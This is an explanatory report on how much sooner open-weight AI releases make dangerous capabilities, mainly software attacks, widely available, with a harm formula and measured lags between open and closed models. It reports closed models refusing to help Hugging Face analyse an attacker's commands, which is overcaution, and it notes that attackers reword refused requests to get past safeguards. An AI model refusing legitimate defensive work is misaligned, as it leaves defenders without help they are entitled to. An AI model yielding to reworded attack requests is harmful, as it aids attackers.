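# Open-weight AI releases and how much sooner they make dangerous capabilities widely available

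## What it means for a release to bring a capability forward

An open-weight AI model, such as DeepSeek's R1 or Meta's Llama 4, is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine what it produces from a given input. Outsiders can use a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude models, only through a service its developer controls, like a chat application or an interface for other software. Many people call open-weight models "open source", though most developers who publish weights keep the training data and training code private.

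Open weights let a hospital run a model without sending patient records to anyone, and they let researchers with small budgets study and adapt systems they could never have trained. They also give access to people whom the provider of a closed model would have turned away, which can be dangerous when the model is capable of things like finding exploitable flaws in software. But a developer with a dangerous capability is rarely the only one close to it. If a rival would have published an equivalent model six months later, the release made the capability widely available six months early, and the harm it added is the harm that results from those six months.

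### Why nobody can recall published weights

A developer that has published a model's weights cannot suspend users, tighten filters or withdraw the model for copies already out, as the provider of a closed model can. Hosting platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete a model, which deters many casual misusers, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) a motivated person can still get it from anyone who stored or rehosted a copy. Some developers skip the hosting platforms. Mistral AI, for example, released its model Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed so that no single party controls it. This example comes from the *Background* chapter of the 2024 report to the president on open weights by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency.

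Users can also retrain, or fine-tune, a published model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, which develops the open-weight GLM models, produced the framework together. It describes open-weight releases as "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic keeps its Claude models closed, made a similar point in July 2026, writing that released weights "cannot be withdrawn". In the same statement, he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

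A developer that withholds a model's weights can still publish them later, but it cannot withdraw them once they are published. Once a capability is widely available, it stays that way, so a release can change only when it becomes widely available.

### Does an equivalent exist, and when would one have existed?

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what would exist without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gave the idea the form that most later writers use. It compares the misuse risk of an open model with that of closed models and older technology such as web search, in six steps. An assessor names the threat and the people behind it, describes the existing risk, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily defenders could respond, and states the remaining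 uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven published studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six.

They also assessed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for automated detection of software flaws, partly because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the same ones. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because anyone could adapt an open image model to depict a particular person. Marginal risk depends on when it is assessed, and the judgement about software dates from early 2024. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) report in *The Oracle's Gambit* that by 2026 Mozilla had used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser before the model's public release.

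The phrase "without it" raises two questions. The existence question is whether an equivalent tool exists today. The timing question is when an equivalent would have become widely available if the developer had withheld the model. Developers mostly work with the existence question. Tse and colleagues, for instance, recommend comparing a new model with existing tools and closed models, and they regard the added risk as minimal where the model only repeats what is already cheap and accessible. NTIA likewise counts a risk as marginal only if future open models pose it beyond the risk from weights already in circulation.

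The two questions can have opposite answers. Suppose developer A has a model with a dangerous capability that no other model has, whether open or closed, but a rival will publish an open equivalent in one month. Developer B has a model that only matches a closed one already on sale, but the closed model's provider checks its customers and blocks dangerous requests, and nobody else will publish an open equivalent for fifteen months. A reviewer who asks only whether the capability already exists would worry about A's release and approve B's. But A's release brings unsupervised access forward by one month, and B's brings it forward by fifteen. If a month of such access does equal harm in both cases, B's release adds fifteen times as much harm as A's.

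Kapoor and colleagues would not have missed B. They tell assessors to examine how good the closed service's defences are, and they allow comparison with hypothetical baselines as well as the status quo, which leaves room for the timing question. But none of their six steps calls for a date. They also acknowledge that their framework has no way to weigh the benefits of a release against its risks. The existence question still has one important use. If the same users already have access, without oversight, to an adequate substitute, meaning another model or tool that gives them the same capability for the task in question, the release does not bring that capability forward and the estimate is finished.

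### The added-harm formula

Count months from the date on which the developer could publish, so that t = 1 is the first month, t = 2 the next, and so on. The added harm of publishing at once is then:

**H = Σ r(t) × [P₁(t) − P₀(t)]**

- H is the added harm, in whatever unit the reviewer chooses, such as dollars of damage or deaths.
- Σ means that the reviewer adds up the expression for every month, out to some horizon.
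- r(t) is the monthly risk, the expected harm from wide availability during month t compared with the same month without it.
- P₁(t) is the probability that the capability is widely available at the start of month t if the developer publishes.
- P₀(t) is the same probability if the developer does not. This is the counterfactual.

If the monthly risk r is the same in every month, the formula simplifies to **H = r × A**, where A, the number of months advanced, is the sum of the differences P₁(t) − P₀(t). Adding up each month's probability that a capability is still unavailable gives the expected number of months before it arrives, so A equals the expected wait without the release minus the expected wait with it.

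Model X, a hypothetical release, can turn a newly disclosed software flaw into a working attack with little human help. Publishing it would make this capability widely available at once, so P₁(t) is 1 throughout. Without it, there would be a one-in-eight chance each month that another developer publishes an adequate substitute, given that none has done so yet. Each month of wide availability causes $5 million in expected damage. All of these figures are invented, and the damage figure is the one a reviewer would be least able to look up.

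| Start of month | Chance a substitute is already out | Difference the release makes | Added harm that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% | $5.0 million |
| 4 | 33% | 67% | $3.3 million |
| 7 | 55% | 45% | $2.2 million |
| 13 | 80% | 20% | $1.0 million |
| 25 | 96% | 4% | $0.2 million |

With a constant one-in-eight chance each month, the expected wait is eight months, so A is 8 and the added harm is $40 million. Some of that harm falls after month eight, because there is a one-in-five chance that the world would still have lacked the capability after a full year. A reviewer who cut the sum off at twelve months would count only about 6.4 of the eight months. If there is a real chance that nobody else would ever publish, the sum keeps growing as more months are counted, and the result starts to depend heavily on the choice of horizon.

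The short form rests on several assumptions. It treats a capability as either widely available or not, although real substitutes are often better at one task and worse at another. It assumes that a month of access is equally harmful whichever model supplies it. It also assumes that a month of access in 2027 is as harmful as one in 2028, which is false if defenders are using the interval to prepare (the policy researcher Helen Toner calls this interval the adaptation buffer). In that case the reviewer has to return to the longer formula and let r(t) vary. Neither version includes benefits, but the reviewer can add them to either one by subtracting the harm of each month of early access from its benefit.

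The formula also covers one capability at a time. If rivals learn from Model X and build the next, more dangerous model sooner, H does not include the resulting harm.

### Where the idea comes from

Arguments about timing go back at least to February 2019, when OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but withheld the largest version for fear of misuse, releasing smaller versions in stages. Critics replied that malicious actors could easily build their own. Two master's students at Brown University set out to prove this by replicating the model and publishing the result. OpenAI released the largest version's weights 264 days after the announcement, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026). The critics and the company in effect disagreed about the size of P₀(t).

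In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) broke that dispute down into a list of factors. The central one is "counterfactual possession", in which a would-be attacker gets the knowledge even without publication. An attacker might discover it independently, learn it from other attackers, or read it when a different research group publishes the same thing. The more likely any of these is, the less a given publication adds. They inferred that publication most helps people of middling ability, who can apply a result but could not have found it themselves.

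Although Shevlane and Dafoe list publication by another group, they argue that researchers should leave it out of the decision and ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This is a serious objection to counting months advanced. Suppose five developers will each be able to publish equivalent weights, one month apart, and a sixth, whom no agreement could bind, is two years behind the leader. The leader calculates that its release brings the capability forward by one month, because the next developer would have published anyway. The other four calculate that their releases don't bring it forward at all. Yet if all five had held back, the capability would have arrived twenty-four months later, and their estimates account for only one of those months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a closely related point when it warns that small marginal risks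 can add up over successive releases, as does NTIA when it remarks that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

Despite the objection, the one-month figure is right for a company that decides alone, because it cannot bind the other four and so cannot choose a delay of twenty-four months. A legislature or an industry body can choose that delay, so the twenty-four-month figure is the relevant one for them. The one-month figure is therefore misleading when used to argue against a common rule.

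Timing entered official US policy with NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024). The agency found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It advised the government to watch closed models for early warning because, as its chapter *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* explains, open models would probably show similar behaviour "within months or years". Companies and advocacy groups that estimated the delay between closed and open models at the time mostly put it between six months and a year and a half, while Meta and EleutherAI, which both publish open models, doubted that anyone could give a reliable general figure. In its *Recommendations* chapter, NTIA calls this delay the "policymaking runway" and argues that restrictions work best before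 a capability first appears in an open model, because afterwards it may be impossible to remove.

The runway is the lag between a closed model reaching a capability level and an open-weight model matching it. It is easy to confuse with months advanced. If a closed model gains a capability in January, a developer publishes an open equivalent in July, and the next open equivalent would have followed in September, the lag is six months and the July release advanced the capability by two months. People quote lags when they need months advanced partly because lags are much easier to measure.

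Formal models of delay appeared in 2026. Commey treats the time each group of users would wait for an adequate substitute as random. What a release adds for a group by a given date is then the capability's usefulness multiplied by the chance that the group would still lack it without the release, which is the same weighting as in the table above. Landolt and colleagues object that the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind govern whether to deploy a model but don't model when to deploy it. In their game-theoretic model, a laboratory chooses how long defenders have a model before the public does, weighing the protection this gives against the drawbacks of delay. However, the attackers get their capability only from the laboratory's own release and cannot find a substitute while they wait. Commey's model therefore better suits a reviewer who is mainly uncertain about what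 other developers are about to publish.

### From the formula to an estimate

An estimate for a real release has four steps, which must be done in order because each one determines what the next means. The reviewer first defines wide availability by specifying the capability, the users and the equipment. A model that needs a rack of specialised chips may be available to a company but not to a lone attacker, and the two cases have different counterfactuals.

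Once the definition is settled, the reviewer can assign probabilities to when an adequate substitute would have arrived without the release. These probabilities greatly affect the estimated harm. If the monthly chance of a substitute for Model X were one in twenty instead of one in eight, the months advanced would rise from eight to twenty and the added harm from $40 million to $100 million.

The reviewer next estimates the harm and benefit of making the capability available a month sooner. The reviewer can then consider delaying the release, as well as publishing now or never. Suppose the developer of Model X waits three months. There is a one-in-three chance that someone else publishes a substitute in that time, and then releasing Model X no longer brings anything forward. If no one does, the expected lead is still eight months, because the monthly chance of a substitute appearing has not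 changed. Averaged over both cases, the expected lead falls from eight months to about 5.4, and the added harm falls from $40 million to about $27 million. The developer then has to decide whether avoiding $13 million of expected damage is worth three months in which its legitimate users may have to do without the model.

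## Deciding what counts as wide availability

An estimate that Model X brings a capability forward by eight months is meaningful only if the reviewer specifies which capability, which users, and what has to happen before those users have it. For example, a developer may be about to publish a small model that finds software flaws and runs on a gaming computer. If the developer holds it back, a rival will publish an equally able but enormous model in two months, and the next small one will come out in a year. The release then brings the capability forward by two months for a company with its own servers and by twelve for a hobbyist. If an older open model can already find these flaws on a gaming computer, the figure for both is zero.

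### Naming the task

"Cyber capability" is too broad a category to have a single date for when it became widely available. Commey points out that one model can substitute for another at discovering vulnerabilities but not at autonomous intrusion, where the model breaks into a network and moves through it without human direction.

Reliability matters more in an intrusion than in a search for flaws, where a failed attempt wastes only computing time. If a model finds a particular flaw in one attempt out of five, someone who runs it ten times has an 89% chance of finding the flaw. An intrusion is a chain of steps, most of which depend on earlier ones, so a small difference in reliability can decide whether it works. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 32-step attack only 19% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it 72% of the time.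 These figures are crude because a model can often retry a failed step, though on a real network each failure may also alert the defenders.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a similar split. The open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5 on short security tasks, but it did not get as far as the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. AISI could not tell whether models stalled because they lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or could not sustain a long plan. A reviewer therefore has to specify the whole task and a success rate, and test possible substitutes on that task.

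### Describing the users

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, compared the safety policies of twelve AI developers and found that many describe the people they worry about with undefined labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced". The company Magic's policy was more exact, describing a malicious actor at the level of a talented computer science undergraduate, with three months and $1 million of computing. DeepSeek and MiniMax, which release weights and so cannot correct a wrong guess later, had published hardly any such descriptions.

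Zhang proposes describing users by their skill with AI, knowledge of the relevant field, organisation, equipment, money and time. Each attribute has four or five levels. The levels for money range from under $1,000 to over $10 million. For equipment, Zhang distinguishes between equipment that users control themselves and equipment that somebody else can take away, such as a university's computing cluster.

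The date a capability becomes available to someone can depend on their technical skill and budget. People who have only used chatbots gain little on the day a developer publishes weights, and may have to wait until someone packages the model in an application. People who can set up a server and pay for it can start that day.

### The four dates of Kimi K3

Commey recommends recording four dates for each model: when it is announced, when hosted access starts, when its weights are published, and when a particular kind of user can run it. These dates sometimes nearly coincide. OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models the day it announced them, and the smaller one needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, so many people could run it at home immediately.

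Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a harder case. Moonshot AI announced the model and opened hosted access on 16 July, promising the weights by 27 July (*Kimi K3*, 2026). It released them on 27 July. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot AI recommends running it on 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that do most AI computing.

Commey cites that recommendation as evidence that a downloadable model can be far from usable for anyone without such equipment. But the recommended 64 is for running K3 efficiently, and the minimum is much lower. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the team behind a program for running language models, K3 barely fits on a single server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips. With the B200, an earlier chip with less memory, it needs at least sixteen.

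Users can also rent the chips instead of owning them. On 28 July, the day after K3's weights came out, the cloud company Hyperstack ran the model on 32 older H100 chips, which it rents out for $64 an hour in total. The model was answering requests eleven minutes after the software started. A competent user with a few hundred dollars could therefore have run their own copy of K3 for an afternoon almost as soon as it was public. Running it for a month would cost about $46,000.

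| Date in 2026 | Event | Who could use K3 from then on |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Announcement and hosted access | Moonshot AI's customers, under its control |
| 27 July | Publication of the weights | Organisations with a suitable server |
| 28 July | Demonstration on rented chips | Skilled users who can pay about $64 an hour |
| No date yet | Full model on one gaming card | Hobbyists |

The last row may stay empty for K3 itself. Its weights take up about 1,560 gigabytes, and a top gaming card has 32 gigabytes of memory. Unsloth, which makes compressed versions of open models, has shrunk K3 to 594 gigabytes, but that version is considerably less accurate. It runs on a high-end desktop, such as a Mac Studio linked to a second device with 128 gigabytes of memory. A reviewer would have to test whether the compressed model can still do the dangerous task before entering a date for people with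 such machines.

### Reaching home computers

Hobbyists are more likely to get K3's capabilities from a later, smaller model than from K3 itself. In August 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best models of six to twelve months earlier. It cautioned that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the delay in real use may be somewhat longer.

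That finding is now more than a year old. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research with entries up to late October 2026, includes nothing newer on consumer hardware. Other evidence from 2026 is weaker. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) reports that the best open model that fits on a laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory scored 10 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of many benchmarks, in May 2024 and 47 in May 2026. These scores show fast improvement on unchanged hardware, but they don't measure the delay behind the best closed models.

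In a conference talk, *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) forecast that in roughly 18 months one gaming card would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from June 2026. If the forecast is right, a gaming card will reach that level nearly two years after the release of the closed model that AISI found comparable to GLM-5.2 on short security tasks. This is one practitioner's guess, and Epoch AI measured general benchmarks, so the two figures don't strictly conflict. Still, a reviewer worried about attackers with gaming computers should not assume that the delay is at most a year.

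### When a closed model already counts

A closed model does not normally make a dangerous capability widely available, but this depends on how well its provider enforces its controls. If the provider neither checks its customers nor blocks the task in question, the model gives those customers much of what open weights would. The reviewer needs to know how often the stated users would succeed in getting the model to do the task.

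There is little published evidence on how often closed models refuse security tasks. *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's model card for K3, counts how often they declined work on the company's own 80-task coding test, which includes some security tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol refused ten tasks and GPT-5.5 refused three. Claude Fable 5 refused one, and the service switched to a fallback on thirteen others. The share of security tasks blocked was probably higher than the share of all 80 tasks, which include ordinary programming. But a real attacker would reword a refused request and try again.

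Safeguards can also make a closed model unavailable to people with good reasons to use it. Commey reports that when Hugging Face investigated a break-in to its systems in July 2026, commercial models refused to analyse the attacker's commands. The company finished the work with a copy of GLM-5.2 running on its own machines. A reviewer trying to date when defenders could do this analysis would have been wrong to count the closed models.

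Monitoring works better against long tasks than short ones. A customer who needs one short piece of attack code may have it before anyone at the provider looks at the account, while an intrusion that takes many hours gives the provider many chances to notice and cut the customer off. The same closed model can therefore count as available for the short task but not for the long one.

If a quarter of the stated users can already get past a closed model's safeguards and use it for the task, publishing weights gives new access only to the other three-quarters, and the reviewer should count only the harm from those users. Users can also lose access to a closed model if the provider repairs a weak filter, which brings P₀(t), the chance that the capability is available without the release, back down.

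### How price moves the date

A model is not available to the stated users if they cannot afford it, whatever its safeguards. In its July 2026 tests on simulated networks, AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices.

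A low cost per run can be misleading if the run fails, so AISI also compared costs on short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. The open models were cheaper for the same result on those tasks. The comparison with DeepSeek V4-Pro is less useful for the long network attack. A user with $100 could attempt the attack 84 times with that model, but repetition won't help if the model gets stuck at the same step each time.

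Suppose a group can spend $50 on each attempt at such an attack. At these prices, it could not have afforded to use Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, even if Anthropic had allowed it. In June 2026 it could afford GLM-5.2, which got about as far through the network. The group therefore gained the capability seven months later than a group that could spend $100 and get past the safeguards. Falling prices can also make a capability available sooner without a new release, for example when the cost of renting chips drops enough for a new group of users to run an old model.

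AISI's figures probably understate what a secretive user would pay. They are prices for a hosted service, where many customers share the same chips and the company running it could refuse or record their requests. AISI ran the open models through other providers and warns that real costs may vary. Someone who wants a private copy has to pay for a whole machine, even while it sits idle. At Hyperstack's rate, $1,000 pays for less than sixteen hours of running K3. The figures also leave out the attacker's labour, as Commey notes.

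### The specification for Model X

So far, Model X has meant a model that turns newly disclosed software flaws into working attacks with little human help. That definition is too loose to use because an open-weight model can already do something similar. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack. Model X would make the same kind of attack affordable to people with very little money.

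| Element | Specification |
|---|---|
| Capability | Given the published fix for a flaw in widely used software, write a working attack within 24 hours. The model must succeed in at least half of attempts, with no human help after the first instructions, at a computing cost of no more than $50 per attempt. |
| Users | One to four people who can set up a model on a rented server and know the basics of software security, but could not write such an attack themselves. They have $1,000 and one month, and only equipment that anyone can buy or rent. |
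| Qualifying event | The first day on which these users can run a model with this capability, within their budget, from published weights and without a model provider that could monitor, refuse or withdraw their access. |

Model X runs on one rented server with eight chips. At $2 per chip per hour, the rate Hyperstack charged for its H100s, the server costs $16 an hour. Each attempt takes three hours and costs $48, so the group can afford about twenty attempts and expect at least ten working attacks. Its members can rent the server on the day the weights are published, so the capability becomes available that day, as assumed in the table in the first section. Another assumption in the example is that any closed model with this capability blocks these users.

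GLM-5.3 is not an adequate substitute here, since one attack would use up the group's entire budget. If the reviewer had described a criminal group with $50,000 and allowed $1,000 per attack, GLM-5.3 might already qualify, at least for Firefox, in which case releasing Model X would not make the capability widely available any sooner. A developer eager to publish could therefore get a low estimate by describing richer attackers. Zhang proposes describing the users in writing before testing begins, much as medical researchers commit to an analysis plan before a trial. A release review should likewise specify the users before anyone estimates when a substitute would arrive.

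The one-in-eight monthly chance of a substitute and the $5 million of monthly damage both refer to this specification. A reviewer who also wanted to cover the criminal group would need a separate pair of figures for it.

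## Measuring how long open models take to match closed ones

If the developer publishes Model X, nobody can observe when a substitute would have appeared without it. Researchers can observe only how far open models lag behind closed ones, and estimates published since October 2025 range from about two to ten months. Much of that range comes from differences in what the researchers tested and how they calculated the lag, so a reviewer who uses a figure without checking both could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

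### From a score to a number of months

The standard way to measure an open model's lag is to find the first closed model that reached the same score on a test and count the days between their releases. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, applied this method to Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot AI's successor to K3. Its weights came out on 4 November 2026, and it scored 337 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model to reach that score, had come out 64 days earlier.

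Raschka also gives a lag of 93 days for the same model, measured on 3 December, 29 days after the release, when K3.1 Pro was still the best open model. Counted this way, the lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model, and then it drops. For Amazon's Ergo, the best open-weight model from a US developer, the lag was 175 days at release and 177 on 3 December, because it came out only on 1 December.

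A study that averages the lag over releases will find a shorter one than a study that averages it over days, because the lag grows between releases. Suppose a new open model comes out every four months and always matches the best closed model of three months earlier. The lag is three months at each release and grows to seven just before the next, so daily measurements would average five months.

Epoch AI's two general estimates differ in a similar way. In October 2025, Epoch AI averaged over capability levels, measuring how long open models took to match closed ones at each score on its Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks. The average since January 2023 was 3.5 months (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3), which the headline rounded to about three months. In May 2026, it averaged over days instead, from 1 January to 28 May, and found a gap of four months. Epoch AI described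 this as slightly larger than before, but four months is well inside the earlier confidence interval and the method had changed, so the two figures are poor evidence that open models had fallen further behind.

Researchers also have to decide how close two scores must be to count as a match. In its October analysis, Epoch AI counted DeepSeek-V2 (125) as having caught up with GPT-4 (126) because the difference was not statistically significant. For the May analysis, it repeatedly resampled its benchmark data and recalculated every model's score. An open model counted as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of these recalculations. If Epoch AI had instead required the open model's best-estimate score to be strictly higher, the measured lag would have been six months instead of four.

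Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reaches a similar figure from different data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task, measured by how long it would take a person, at which a model succeeds half the time. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's results and estimated that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months. It also estimated that this task length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. At that rate, a 4.4-month lead (0.8 of a doubling) means the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open ones can. Mozilla describes its calculation as a simplified reproduction. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which relies on outside data for this question, puts the general gap at four to eight months.

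### Looking backward and looking forward

DeepSeek's R1, published on 20 January 2025, matched a level that OpenAI's o1-preview had reached 130 days earlier, on 12 September 2024. This gap measures both how old the closed models were that the best open model could match in January and how long o1-preview's lead lasted from September.

A release reviewer usually wants the forward-looking answer, to learn how soon today's closed capabilities will spread. But nobody can measure a lead that has not ended yet, and averaging only the leads that have ended makes the gap look too short. Among closed models released in the past six months, for example, any that an open model has already matched were matched in under six months, and the ones that will take a year are missing from the data. Researchers mostly report backward-looking gaps for this reason.

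AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed like closed models four to seven months older. Those models came out before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability AISI had ever observed. In July, AISI warned that its result could not predict whether open models would repeat those jumps.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported in late September that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on software without human help. Five months earlier, Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview as the first model able to do this. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work at Anthropic, which competes with open models. Both models having this ability also does not mean that they are equally capable. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared scores on Epoch AI's cyber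 index and found that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

### Lucky scores and missing models

Test scores depend partly on luck, and the first model to cross a threshold is more likely than most to have been lucky. Suppose three closed models and one open model are equally capable, and each has a 30% chance of scoring above some threshold when tested. The chance that at least one closed model crosses it is 66%, compared with 30% for the open model. A researcher could easily record that a closed model crossed first even though the models were equally capable. This bias lengthens the measured lag when testers evaluate more closed models than open ones, as they typically do.

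Missing results can distort the measured lag in either direction. If nobody tests the first open model to reach a given level, the measured lag keeps growing until somebody tests a later one, so it ends up too long. Epoch AI thought this was happening in October 2025, because it did not yet have enough results to score gpt-oss-120b or MiniMax-M2. If the missing results are for the first closed model to reach that level, the measurement starts late and the lag ends up too short.

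Comparisons of open and closed models most often leave out closed models that developers have not released. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) note in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They also consider that Anthropic may have finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before it released Fable 5. Ergo reached Fable 5's level 175 days after that release. If Anthropic already had a model at that level in mid-February, Ergo reached it 289 days after Anthropic did.

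The right start date depends on who is preparing. A government that can test unreleased models has the full 289 days to prepare, while a software company that first learns of the capability when it can buy access has 175.

### Public tests and private tests

Published estimates of the lag differ most between benchmarks with public questions and those with secret ones. A comparison of 17 benchmarks, with about 110 data points, found that open models were four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. For most benchmarks, the researchers set a threshold at every five percentage points and measured how long after a closed model an open model crossed each one. They discarded a threshold if an important untested model would probably have crossed it first. Claude Opus 4.7 initially judged which thresholds to discard, and the researchers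 overruled it in several cases.

The obvious explanation is that developers of open models train more heavily towards the public tests. Epoch AI considers this plausible and gives it as one reason its four-month figure may be too low. Cloutier and colleagues point out that a developer can train a model on practice tasks that closely mimic a benchmark, which doesn't require copying the test questions. Kimi K3 may come out ahead of Claude Fable 5 in their combined score, yet they still prefer Fable 5 for daily work. They attribute this partly to the software Anthropic has built around its models, so their preference is only weak evidence about the models themselves.

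Other causes may account for some of the difference. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open models through outside hosting companies, where a faulty setup can lower the scores without anyone noticing. OpenAI's access to material from FrontierMath, one of the private mathematics benchmarks, may have helped closed models. All three benchmarks that the researchers classed as reasoning tests are also private, so some of the longer lag may come from the subject matter. Eight to ten months may therefore be too high, but a reviewer should still expect the lag on unfamiliar tasks to be longer than public scores suggest.

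### Short cyber tasks and long ones

AISI measured the lag separately on short and long security tasks. Each short task tested one skill, such as finding a flaw or working out what a program does without its source code. Of the 70 short tasks, 18 were suitable for people with technical training but little security experience, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which came out five months before it.

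The lags were longer on the simulated 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 was just under seven months behind Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro was more than seven months behind the best closed models, since it got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models for cyber work even when it was new. AISI regards the long-task results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

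The security company Irregular found the same pattern with different tests. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GLM-5.2 showed technical depth comparable to that of Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on tasks with a clear boundary. But it solved none of the challenges in a set that required sustained work from start to finish, and the three closed models did better on that set.

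AISI had found lags of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed. AISI said it had not tuned its setup to get the most out of the open models, so the actual gap may be slightly smaller.

### The later test of Kimi K3

AISI planned to test Kimi K3 in the same way once the weights were public. Before then, on 23 July, it published a first result with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is based on only a few tests because of how Moonshot AI was hosting the model. On the simulated attack, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best US models averaged 28.5.

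The assessment does not include a lag in months, and the difference of about eleven steps cannot be converted to months without knowing when a closed model first averaged 17 steps. The earlier AISI results provide only a rough upper limit, which is that K3 was less than eight months behind closed models on this task. K3 got further than GLM-5.2, which had got about as far as Opus 4.5, and Opus 4.5 was eight months old when K3's weights came out.

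The measured delay also depends on how often a model must succeed. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven out of ten. K3 is already a concern if a reviewer considers one success in ten dangerous enough, but no open model has yet reached the 50% success rate that the specification for Model X requires.

The institutes also used ExploitBench, which tests something closer to what Model X does. It gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and records how far the model gets towards a working attack. The highest level is arbitrary code execution, where attackers can run any program they like on the target. K3 never reached it, while the most capable closed models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. V8 is only one target, but these results suggest that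 even the best closed models of July 2026 were borderline matches for Model X's specification, so the lag for that exact capability had hardly begun.

### Why one model can have several lags

K3 was much closer to the best closed models in other fields. On the general index that Raschka used, it was 95 days behind when its weights came out. According to Mozilla, it had no lag in building websites, where it debuted in first place in a ranking based on developers' blind votes. In a test of professional office work, it was 92 Elo points behind Fable 5, which by the usual formula means judges would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. Visual reasoning is another field where open models trail by more than the general figure. Epoch AI found them about seven months behind on a test using photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture.

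The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests a reason for K3's weakness in cyber work. A US official had accused Moonshot AI of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so a model trained on Claude's outputs would see many examples of good programming but few of good hacking. This explanation is a guess, since K3's training data is undisclosed. If it is right, the safeguards on closed models slow the spread of some capabilities more than others, and the general lag will poorly predict how soon open models gain the capabilities that closed developers try hardest to block.

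A developer can also deliberately weaken one capability. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks before releasing it. The model's 64-day lag on a general index therefore cannot be assumed to apply to cyber work.

| Measurement | Lag | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| General index, 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months | Wide confidence interval |
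| General index, January to May 2026 | 4 months | Becomes 6 if the open model must score strictly higher |
| Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months | Developers can train towards them |
| Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | Faulty hosting may lower open models' scores |
| Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months | Simplified calculation |
| Short cyber tasks, July 2026 | 4 to 5 months | Excludes long attacks |
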